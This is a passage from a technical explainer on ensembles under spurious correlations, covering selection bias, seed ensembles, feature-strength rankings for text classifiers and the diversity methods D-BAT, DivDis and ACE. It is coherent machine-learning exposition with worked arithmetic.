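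The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and choosing the inputs well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. On the digit and vehicle images, Lee and colleagues needed one label when they picked an input on which the two members disagreed most, while 32 labels were enough with randomly picked inputs.

### The best of many noisy scores

Taking the maximum over members also biases the score upward. Suppose 20 members have learned nothing about animals and guess independently on 100 conflict examples. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best member will typically get about 59%. That is a normalised score of 0.19 if single-feature models reach 100%, but 0.50 if they reach only 68.7%, as on the CIFAR-10 photographs in the collages. In the second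 case, an ensemble of guessers appears to have half-learned the feature.

More test data shrinks the bias. With 400 conflict examples, the highest score would average about 55%. The bias also depends on how much the members' errors vary. Perfect background classifiers all score exactly 50% against the animal label on a balanced set, however many there are. This is probably why the best of the 32 ordinary networks that Teney and colleagues trained on the collages, which all followed the digit, got no more than 51.2% on any other part. Taking the maximum raises the score more for large ensembles and for those with varied errors, so comparing raw maxima can favour a method that has only made its members erratic.

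A second held-out set removes the upward bias. We use the first set to choose the best member for each feature, and report only that member's accuracy on the second. In the example, the member that scored 59% by lucky guessing would be expected to score 50% on new photographs. If there is only one test set, we can split it in half, choose on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. The result tends to be slightly too low, because we will sometimes choose a member that is not the best.

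Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show how large the bias can get when each choice depends on little data. They trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. They use "coverage" differently, counting a problem as covered if a copy's success rate on it was at least 10%. Choosing the best copy separately for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy.

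Cakiroglu and colleagues then shuffled the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five copies, which erased any real differences between them. The shuffled data still gave an average gap of 9.6 points. When they chose copies using eight of the answers and scored them on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points. Using a whole test set to choose a single member is much safer because it uses hundreds of answers instead of 16.

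The bias can also make a competing method look worse than it is. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* compared a majority vote of three language models with the best of the three. The vote did better in 9.98% of ensembles when the best model was chosen and scored on the same questions, and in 18.71% when it was chosen on one half of the questions and scored on the other.

A stricter check uses a second dataset from another source. Teney and colleagues compared a collection of networks trained to differ from each other with an ordinary collection. They took the network from each that did best on art paintings and tested it on detecting horses and people in a different set of images. The network from the collection trained to differ scored an image containing the target above one without it 79.66% of the time, compared with 74.57% for the network from the ordinary collection. The gap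 on the paintings had been only about one percentage point, so luck in choosing the maximum probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, although the comparison involves only one network from each collection.

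## How many alternatives different random seeds find

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same model several times and change only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Such an ensemble covers the intended feature only if some seeds lead the model to learn it, so the ensemble's value depends on how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

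Suppose one run learns the intended feature with probability $p$, where "learns" means reaching a normalised score that the experimenter set in advance. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ runs learns it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.05$, an ensemble of five has a 23% chance of including the intended feature. Raising the chance to 95% requires $0.95^N \le 0.05$, which takes 59 runs. The cost climbs quickly as $p$ falls:

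| $p$ | Chance with 5 runs | Chance with 20 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 18% | 299 |

The formula also shows that a small ensemble's failure to learn the feature is weak evidence that a larger one would fail too. If none of 20 runs learns the feature, $p$ could still be as high as about 14%, because at that value all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. If only five runs were trained and all failed, $p$ could by the same standard be as high as 45%.

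Each value of $p$ applies to one dataset and one training recipe, and using an average over tasks overestimates the success rate. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average is 0.05, for which the formula predicts 95% success with 59 runs. The actual rate would be about 50%, because 59 runs would almost always succeed on the first half of the tasks and never on the second.

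### When one feature is much simpler

Early evidence suggested that $p$ is close to zero when one feature is much simpler than the others. In 2020, Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The sign of the first number gives the label. The second number also gives the label, but by a more complicated rule, since it is 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The rest are noise. After training, the network's weights on the first number are larger than those on the second by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. So the chance that a random seed leads the network to rely mainly on the second number shrinks towards zero, at least for this network and initialization.

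Shah and colleagues also tried two standard schemes for drawing the initial weights, each at four scales from 0.1 to 10, and the networks relied on the simplest feature every time. A network did keep some reliance on the complex features when the researchers trained it first on those features alone and then on the full data. This method requires knowing in advance which feature is the simple one, so that it can be left out of the first stage.

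The same paper tested ensembles on two artificial datasets. In one, a simple feature could predict the label with at most 75% accuracy, while many complex features predicted it perfectly. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because every member used the simple feature and made mistakes on the same inputs. This failure is more serious than one under complete correlation, because the labels here favoured the complex features.

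In the other dataset, where all the features were equally complex, different seeds led to different features, and ensembles of 5 and 10 models improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles help in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by finding complex ones such as shape.

Ten failures alone would allow $p$ to be as high as 26%. Results from Teney and colleagues give a tighter limit. They trained 32 ordinary networks on four-part collages, five times over, and every network followed the digit. Adding popular regularisers (extra training terms meant to improve generalisation) did not change this. With no successes in 160 networks, $p$ is probably below 1.9% for each of the other three parts. An ensemble of five would then have less than a 9% chance of including, say, a network that follows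 the clothing.

### Seeds that agree on a blend

Different seeds can also converge on a rule that uses several features at once. Lee and colleagues show this with training points in two opposite quadrants of a plane, where the sign of either coordinate gives the label. Existing methods learn the diagonal boundary between the two quadrants, which uses both coordinates equally. On new points spread evenly over all four quadrants, the diagonal rule agrees with the sign of each coordinate 75% of the time. This is a normalised score of 0.5 on both features, and an ensemble of a thousand copies would score the same. In the three-dimensional version, the independently trained models also combined features in this way.

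The features are equally simple in this task and in Shah and colleagues' second dataset, but the seeds converge on a blend of features in this task and choose different features in Shah and colleagues' dataset. The shape of the boundaries probably explains the difference. In this task, a straight line can use both coordinates without becoming more complicated, and tilting it towards the diagonal leaves more room between the two classes. In Shah and colleagues' dataset, combining two features takes a more complicated boundary than using one. For seeds to produce coverage, the features must therefore be hard to combine as well as equally simple.

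Results on photographs are less clear-cut. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds-CC, and its accuracy on the worst cell was 34.8%, well below chance. Using a few labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%, so averaging a good member with a bad one doesn't fully explain the poor result.

The 34.8% is not clearly an improvement over the 7.0% that Lee and colleagues report for a single ordinary network on the same data, because the two experiments probably used different training settings. If single networks in the ensemble experiment had also scored around 7%, picking the better of two would not normally give 36%. The result is also weak evidence about larger ensembles, because this one had only two members. If $p$ were 0.2, a pair would miss the intended feature 64% of the time.

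### One number per feature

The 2026 feature-strength project on text classifiers, the source of the log-odds measure $\Delta$, covers far more cases. Its researchers defined 37 binary text features. Some concern style, such as formality, hedging or language. Others concern content, such as whether the passage contains false claims or gives harmful advice. The rest are marks inserted by a program, such as a random string or a particular emoji. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could fill all four cells of a grid. The researchers trained on each diagonal of each grid, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on Spanish prose against English code, which made 1,326 contests.

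For each contest, they trained classifiers in two main ways, both using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. *Fine-tuning* adjusts all the model's weights until it outputs the right label. A *linear probe* leaves the model unchanged and draws a single flat boundary through its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a passage. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

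The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its *strength* $s$, chosen so that differences in strength match the measured preferences as closely as possible:

$$\Delta_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work the same way. Each player has one rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. Suppose language has a strength of 9, code 3 and lying −4 (these values are invented). A classifier trained on data where language and code always agree should favour language by 6 nats on the conflict examples. If language and lying always agree in the training data instead, it should favour language by 13 nats.

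To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and used them to predict the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The rankings were nearly transitive. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner about as well as chance, so they probably do not explain the ranking.

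The language of the passage and "leetspeak", a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the classifier classified a flat passage about ocean tides, in which every sentence was false, by its tone, with a log-odds of 5.6 nats, or a probability of about 99.6%. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all these safety-relevant features, but only harmful advice gained much.

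AI agents ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The project's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of its conclusions is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story. The ranking held up in several variations, including different label letters and a chat format.

### From strengths to probabilities

The project did not measure ensemble coverage, so the claims about $p$ here are inferred. If one feature is much stronger than the other, nearly every fine-tuning run should follow it, and $p$ for the weaker feature should be close to zero. This would usually happen when the intended feature is one like lying, which is weaker than most others. For example, if all the lies in the training data were emotional, a user who wanted a lie detector could fine-tune 20 copies and get 20 emotion detectors.

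A wrong prediction for fine-tuning can mean that a run happened to learn the weaker feature, or that the single-number model misjudged the pair and every run would follow the supposedly weaker feature. The 7.6% of predictions that were wrong is therefore not the chance that a run learns the weaker feature, and it does not imply that an ensemble of 20 has a 79% chance of including that feature. Reversing the correlation shows that the model can misjudge a pair. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages the other, the classifier learned mood. When the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence, and a model with one number per feature cannot predict both results.

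Near ties are the exception. When two features had about the same strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. However, the roughly 40% of near-tie runs that collapsed to a constant answer followed neither feature. Suppose the other 60% split evenly, so that each feature wins 30% of runs. The probability that $N$ runs include both features is then

$$1 - 2(0.7)^N + (0.4)^N,$$

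where the last term corrects for counting twice the case in which every run collapses. For five runs this is 67%, and for ten it is 94%. Without collapses, five runs would give 94%. The even split is an assumption, but it illustrates how seeds could achieve good coverage on a near tie while finding almost nothing on a lopsided pair.

For linear probes, the seed should hardly matter at all. Let $u_A$ be the change in the average activation when feature A switches from one value to the other, and define $u_B$ in the same way. If the two changes simply add up, the training classes differ by $u_A + u_B$, and a strongly regularised probe points in roughly that direction. The two conflict cells differ by $u_A - u_B$. Multiplying the two gives the probe's preference between the cells:

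$$(u_A + u_B)\cdot(u_A - u_B) = \lVert u_A\rVert^2 - \lVert u_B\rVert^2.$$

The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more, and the measured probe strengths fit this explanation well. The formula doesn't depend on a random start, and training such a probe has a single best solution, so every seed should reach the same boundary. In that case $p$ is either 0 or 1, and training more probes with different seeds doesn't help.

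Using different models instead of different seeds might not help much either. Probe rankings from four other models, including models from two other developers, had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original (1 would mean identical order). For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92, which leaves slightly more room for different models to choose different features.

Mixing methods looks more promising, because the feature strengths from fine-tuning and from probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63. When the two methods rank a pair of features in opposite orders, an ensemble of one fine-tuned model and one probe would cover both features. Probes at different depths could add variety, since the language feature is strong near the start and end of the network but much weaker in the middle. Varying the depth would do little for lying or sycophancy, which stayed near the bottom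 of the ranking at every depth.

Changing the training data or the prompt shifted models' choice of feature more predictably than changing the seed did. Making the losing feature more blatant, for example by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, shifted fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average. That reversed 58% of near ties but did not reverse lopsided contests, and among the probes it reversed only one contest out of 663. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but barely affected probes. Adding one of the two conflict cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, led to correct labels on the other in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 nats. All these changes require knowing the intended feature, whereas retraining with new seeds does not.

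### A shortcut that seeds can escape

Larger ensembles help when the shortcut is hard to learn. Hidayat varied this difficulty in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026). Each image showed the black silhouette of a handwritten digit on a photograph, and each of the ten digits had its own set of $B$ photographs. A network could therefore get every training label right by memorising which photograph went with which digit. It had ten photographs to memorise when $B = 1$ and 640 when $B = 64$. In the main test, Hidayat swapped the sets of photographs among the digits, so familiar photographs pointed to the wrong digit.

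The table gives accuracy on the digit for a small network of about 62,000 parameters. Each result is the average of 20 runs, with four training starts on each of five versions of the dataset.

| Photographs per digit | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

At $B = 8$ the gain was 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), and most of it came from adding the second network. With very few photographs per digit, both single networks and ensembles almost always followed the photograph. As with the near ties among text features, seeds matter when the shortcut and the intended feature are about equally easy to learn, and here $B$ controls their relative difficulty.

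Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit that the photograph indicated. At $B = 8$, this rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for eight. The 16.3% overstates how much the ensemble still relied on photographs, because it includes test images where the photograph indicated the correct digit, and even a perfect digit classifier would have matched the photograph on those. There must have been some such images, since 16.3% and the ensemble's accuracy of 88.4% add up to more than 100%.

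The gains depended heavily on the training recipe. The results above used squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, which is more usual for classifiers, a single network got about 38% at $B = 8$ and eight networks got about 37%. The largest gain at any $B$ was 5.3 points. Larger networks could memorise more photographs, so they kept following the shortcut for longer. One with 175,000 parameters got only 13.0% at $B = 8$, and averaging two of them never produced a gain clearly different from zero. At $B = 16$, a single network about as large as the two combined beat the pair by 25.4 points.

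These scores are for the averaged prediction, which can hide coverage. If three of eight networks follow the digit and five follow the photograph, the average will usually follow the photograph. If five follow the digit, the average will usually be right. Averaging tends to amplify what most members already do, which may be why it helped a lot at $B = 8$ but only a little at $B = 4$.

Single networks have 37.5% accuracy at $B = 4$. Perhaps about a third of them read the digit well and the rest followed the photograph. Eight runs would then include a good digit classifier 96% of the time. Or perhaps every network used a poor mixture of both, in which case $p$ is zero. The best member's accuracy would distinguish these cases, but the thesis does not report it.

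### Hundreds of probes and no labels

Ensembles could also help when there are no labels for the intended feature, as in *unsupervised elicitation*, which aims to get true answers from a language model on questions that people cannot reliably answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods with planted features. They gave a language model school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, a distracting property. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution. In others, the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

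The planted feature is uncorrelated with the truth here, so this does not test complete correlation. The ambiguity comes from the missing labels. A probe that separates the solutions the professor agrees with from the rest can satisfy an unsupervised training objective as well as one that separates right from wrong. The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model, which is close to the idea of feature strength.

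They argue for ensembles on the basis of coverage, because even if the most salient direction in the model's activations is the wrong one, another might correspond to the truth. They combined 128 or 256 probes of two kinds. *Random probes* are directions drawn at random, which is the nearest equivalent to changing the seed. The others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which guarantees that they differ from one another. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on.

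The PCA ensembles succeeded on one dataset with naturally occurring features, a set of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every other method gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. On a second dataset, of online comments, the PCA ensembles and nearly all the other methods failed. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes the benefit of ensembles as occasional and unreliable.

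Some of the 256 probes may have found the intended feature despite the failures, because the other probes can outweigh a good one in the combined score. One weighting scheme adds the probes one by one and reverses any that disagrees with the running total on at least half of the examples, so the majority sets the direction. The other scheme gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy labelled task of judging which of two numbers is larger. A probe's weight is proportional to $e^{10(a - 0.5)}$, where $a$ is its score on that task and 0.5 is chance.

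Suppose one probe scores 0.9 and the other 255 score 0.5. The good probe gets about 55 times the weight of each of the others, but only 18% of the total. If the other 255 all lean towards toxicity, they can still outvote it. Scoring each probe separately against both features would show whether any had found the intended one, but Canavan and colleagues report only the combined predictions.

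## Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

Retraining with a new seed does nothing to steer the second network away from the shortcut the first one learned. A more direct approach is to train every member to fit the labelled data while penalizing the members for giving the same answers on a second, unlabelled set of inputs. For the cow and camel problem, this unlabelled target set would include cows on sand and camels on grass. If one member classifies those photographs by the background, another can lower the penalty by classifying them by the animal, without anyone having to specify which is right.

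Benoit and colleagues write the shared objective for members $f_1, \dots, f_K$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} A(f_i, f_j).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the labelled data, $A$ measures how much two members agree on the target set, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The three main methods (D-BAT, DivDis and ACE) differ in how they define $A$ and in whether they train the members together.

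### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It works like this:

1. Train a first model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, and start a second model from random weights.
3. At each training step, draw labelled examples and unlabelled inputs. Adjust the second model to get the labels right and to disagree with the first model on the unlabelled inputs.
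4. For each further member, average the penalty over all the earlier ones.

With two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

$$A = -\ln\left(p_1^{(0)}\, p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}\, p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

where $p_i^{(y)}$ is the probability that model $i$ assigns to label $y$. The sum in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99% confident that a cow on sand is a camel. If the second model is equally confident of the same answer, the sum is about 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. If it is 99% confident of "cow", the sum is 0.98 and the penalty is only 0.02.

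The method comes from a worst-case argument. Without target labels, we can't measure the first model's error on the target set. But suppose some function $h^*$ is right on both the training data and the target set. Then $h^*$ is one of the functions that fit the training data, so the first model's target error is at most its largest disagreement with any such function:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h_2 \text{ fits the training data}} \mathcal{L}_T(h_1, h_2).$$

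The second model is an attempt to find the function that reaches this maximum.

The formula allows both models to be trained at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. On a toy task, joint training also produced two models that were both more complicated than the simplest solution. The researchers want to keep the simplest solution in the ensemble because the simplest feature is sometimes the intended one.

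### Why the second model has to use shape

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second of two binary features. Their Theorem 3.1 uses the completely correlated distribution given earlier, in which colour $C$, shape $S$ and label $Y$ are all 0 or all 1. It assumes the first model has learned only colour, so the model gives label 1 a probability of $c$.

The labelled data fix the second model's answers on the two matching cells. The target set contains the two conflict cells in equal shares, and there the penalty becomes

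$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln P_2(Y{=}0 \mid C{=}1, S{=}0) - \ln P_2(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}0, S{=}1)\right].$$

This is zero only if the second model outputs 0 in the first conflict cell and 1 in the second. Its answers are now fixed everywhere:

| Colour | Shape | First model | Second model | What fixes the second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | training label |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | training label |
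| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | disagreement penalty |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | disagreement penalty |

The second model's column is identical to the shape column, so it has learned shape.

The proof depends on the target set containing both kinds of conflict example. If the set held only inputs with colour 1 and shape 0, the second model's output for colour 0 and shape 1 (the last row of the table) would be unconstrained. The model could then output 0 there, which would give the "both" rule instead of the shape rule.

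The proof also excludes inputs whose colour and shape match from the target set. Read literally, the theorem includes them, because it describes a uniform distribution over all combinations of colour, shape and label that never occur in training. Colour 0 and shape 0 with label 1 is one such combination, and a third of the target inputs would have matching colour and shape. On those inputs, the penalty pushes the second model to contradict the answers that the labels require, which is one reason D-BAT's scores depend on the mix rate.

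The assumption about the first model matters just as much. If ordinary training produces the "both" rule instead of a pure colour rule, the first model outputs 0 in both conflict cells. The penalty then forces the second model to output 1 in both, so it learns the "either" rule. The two models disagree on every target input but cover neither feature. Simplicity bias makes this less likely when one feature is much easier to learn than the other.

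An experiment by Daniels and colleagues suggests that a clean first model helps in practice. On the original Waterbirds data, D-BAT classified only 60.2% of the birds correctly, with large differences between runs. When the researchers trained the first model on the true background labels, accuracy rose to 89.6%. Careful tuning may have a similar effect, since Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% on Waterbirds without background labels after tuning $\alpha$ on labelled images from the target distribution.

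Real networks can also learn functions that the theorem's four-row table doesn't allow. A large network could learn to recognise which dataset an image came from, then classify by the background on training-like images and reverse that prediction on all others. It would satisfy both parts of the objective without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a second feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller $\alpha$ for this reason, and their values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to one millionth.

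### DivDis: statistically independent heads

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, trains all its members at once. Lee and colleagues use a single network with several *heads*, which are small output layers that share everything before them. The penalty for two heads is the mutual information between their answers on the target set:

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

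Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target inputs on which head $i$ outputs $a$ and head $j$ outputs $b$. Mutual information measures how much one head's output reveals about the other's, and it is zero when the outputs are statistically independent.

In a target set with equal numbers of photographs in all four cells, knowing that the background head output "cow" doesn't help predict the animal head's output, so their mutual information is 0. Two copies of the background head have the maximum mutual information, $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A background head and its exact inverse also have 0.69, because either output determines the other. Reversing another head's answers therefore doesn't avoid the penalty, which is why Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement.

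A head that outputs "camel" for every target photograph would also have zero mutual information with any other head. To prevent this, DivDis adds a second penalty when the share of each label in a head's answers differs from an expected share, usually the one in the training data. The full objective is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\right),$$

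where the last term measures the distance between the two sets of shares. Each step processes one labelled and one unlabelled batch, so it costs about twice as much as ordinary training, however many heads there are.

Lee and colleagues observed the heads separating on a toy task with points in a plane. For roughly the first 100 steps, the labelled loss fell and both heads learned nearly the same boundary. Then the mutual information fell too, and the heads began to rely on different coordinates.

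Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure. In their version of this toy task, the horizontal and vertical boundaries give opposite answers on every unlabelled point, so their mutual information is at its maximum, and minimising it leads to a diagonal boundary instead. The calculation is correct, but they sampled only the two conflict quadrants, while Lee and colleagues describe a target set that covers all four. With all four, the two boundaries' predictions are independent and DivDis has the right minimum. The objection is therefore about which target sets suit which penalty. They also point out that D-BAT can compute its penalty on a single input, whereas DivDis needs a batch large enough to estimate $p(a,b)$, and this holds more generally.

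### ACE: disagreement where it already exists

D-BAT pushes its models apart on every target input, including ordinary cows on grass. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, pushes only on the inputs where the members already disagree most. With two heads, each training step goes as follows:

1. For every unlabelled input, multiply head 1's probability of "cow" by head 2's probability of "camel". Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
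2. For each of the two pairs of answers, select the $k$ inputs with the highest product.
3. Treat the selected answers as if they were true labels, and train both heads on them along with the real labelled data.

The table works through a small case with $k = 1$. The probabilities are invented.

| Unlabelled photograph | Head 1, "cow" | Head 2, "cow" | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" |
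|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.16 | **0.36** |

ACE selects the cow on sand for the first pair of answers and the camel on grass for the second. Training then moves head 1 towards "cow" for the cow on sand and "camel" for the camel on grass, so head 1 relies more on the animal. Head 2 relies more on the background. The method therefore amplifies a slight initial difference between the heads.

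The loss on the target set is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \left[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\right] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \left[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\right],$$

where $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two selected groups and $\ell$ is the usual loss for head parameters $\theta_i$ on a given label.

The user sets $k$ by stating a minimum mix rate. With batches of 64 unlabelled images, ACE selects 16 images for each pair of answers if the minimum is 0.5 and three if it is 0.1. The quota starts at zero and grows during training, so the heads have some time to learn the labelled task.

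Daniels and colleagues give two further reasons for this design. The selected answers act as fixed labels, so the heads don't train against each other's changing outputs, and joint training is stable. The fixed labels also push the heads towards confident answers, which tends to place their boundaries in the gaps between clusters of inputs. If human concepts such as "cow" form clusters, this should favour heads that use either the animal or the background over heads that use a blend of both. This hypothesis about the data may fail for features that vary smoothly.

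### Which pairs escape the penalty

A penalty is useful for coverage only if pairs that cover the features score better on it than pairs that don't. We can check this by hand for the cow and camel rules. Every pair below fits the training data perfectly. The D-BAT column assumes that the target set contains only conflict examples, and the other columns assume equal numbers of examples in all four cells. ACE has two columns because Daniels and colleagues also use a version with one pooled quota, which picks the strongest disagreements regardless of which head predicts "cow".

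| Pair of rules | D-BAT | DivDis | ACE, separate quotas | ACE, pooled quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | none | none | none | none |
| Background twice | high | high | high | high |
| "Both" and "either" | none | some | high | none |

The "both" and "either" pair covers neither feature, but neither D-BAT nor the pooled version of ACE penalises it. DivDis penalises the pair for its mutual information, which is about 0.08, and adds a second penalty because the "both" rule outputs "cow" for only a quarter of the photographs. ACE with separate quotas penalises the pair heavily, because "both" never outputs "cow" where "either" outputs "camel", so no images can fill one of the two quotas. Daniels and colleagues gave up this protection on their three more realistic datasets, where they used the pooled version because the two kinds of conflict example were far from equally common.

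Adding more members doesn't remove the problem. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ target inputs there are always $2n - 1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none gets more than half right. The background, "both" and "either" rules are an example for $n = 2$, the smallest interesting case. If the target set is one cow on sand and one camel on grass, any two of these rules agree on at most one of the photographs, and none classifies more than one correctly.

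If disagreement alone can't guarantee coverage, good results must have another cause, which Benoit and colleagues argue is the network's own bias. Many functions disagree with the first member, and training tends to find one that the architecture learns easily. With luck, that function uses a feature people recognise.

### The first results

In the experiments from 2022 and 2023, networks often learned the intended feature. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and reported the better one's accuracy on the intended feature. They selected the better network using validation data in which the shortcut was random.

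| Dataset | Intended feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit shape | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit joined to clothing | clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |

The Colored MNIST result goes further than the theorem. With ten digits, D-BAT's penalty only discourages the second model from predicting one digit, which leaves nine alternatives. Networks could satisfy the penalty in many ways, so an accuracy of 90.2% shows that the labelled data and the network's biases strongly narrowed the choice.

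On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, DivDis reached over 75%. Lee and colleagues also tested it on the datasets they had made by deletion, using two heads and 16 labelled target examples to pick the better one. These are accuracies in the worst cell:

| Dataset (intended feature, shortcut) | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird, background) | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth, lipstick) | 57.0% | 85.6% |
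| CelebA-CC (attractive, smiling) | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair, high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC (heavy makeup, big lips) | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (relation between sentences, negation) | 22.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than ordinary training in one case, wavy hair and high cheekbones. An ordinary network already got 71.9% of the worst cell right, so it was probably using the hair most of the time. When ordinary training already learns the intended solution, forcing heads to disagree helps little and can make the good head worse.

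The most informative comparison for coverage is between DivDis and an ordinary ensemble of two on Waterbirds-CC. The better DivDis head got 82.4%, while the better member of the ordinary ensemble got 36.0%. The selection step was the same, so the gain of 46 percentage points came from how the members were made. However, DivDis had the unlabelled target photographs and the ordinary ensemble did not. DivDis still reached 77.5% without the penalty on label shares, so most of the gain doesn't depend on that penalty.

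Lee and colleagues also tried the method of Teney and colleagues, which uses no target set. It trains members to respond most strongly to different changes in a training input. With two members, it reached 33.4% on Waterbirds-CC, slightly below the ordinary ensemble. Pagliardini and colleagues saw similar failures in their own tests, which they attribute to the many ways two networks can satisfy this constraint while using the same information. Teney and colleagues used up to 96 models, so two may be too few.

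### Twenty heads in a plane

Lee and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble with more than two heads could cover every hypothesis of a given kind, rather than just two particular features. They returned to the plane in which the training points fill two opposite quadrants, and trained DivDis with 20 heads, each limited to a straight boundary. The 20 boundaries spread over the whole range of lines consistent with the data, from horizontal to vertical, which includes the diagonal line that ordinary training finds.

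It may seem odd that the heads spread out, since only the horizontal and vertical boundaries are fully independent of each other. One might expect ten heads at each end. The shape of the penalty probably explains it. For two straight boundaries that disagree on a share $d$ of the square, the mutual information is

$$\ln 2 + d \ln d + (1-d)\ln(1-d).$$

When two identical heads come to disagree on 5% of the points, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Increasing disagreement from 45% to 50% lowers it by only 0.005. The penalty therefore rewards separating near-duplicates much more than moving a distant pair further apart.

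This is the most complete coverage in any of these experiments, but the task is unusually small. The two training quadrants meet at a corner, and any boundary that fits the data has to pass through it, so only the angle can vary. Twenty lines evenly spaced across 90 degrees are less than 5 degrees apart, so any consistent line would agree with its nearest head on at least about 98% of the square. Covering a family of hypotheses that can vary in ten independent ways, at the same spacing, would take about ten trillion heads.

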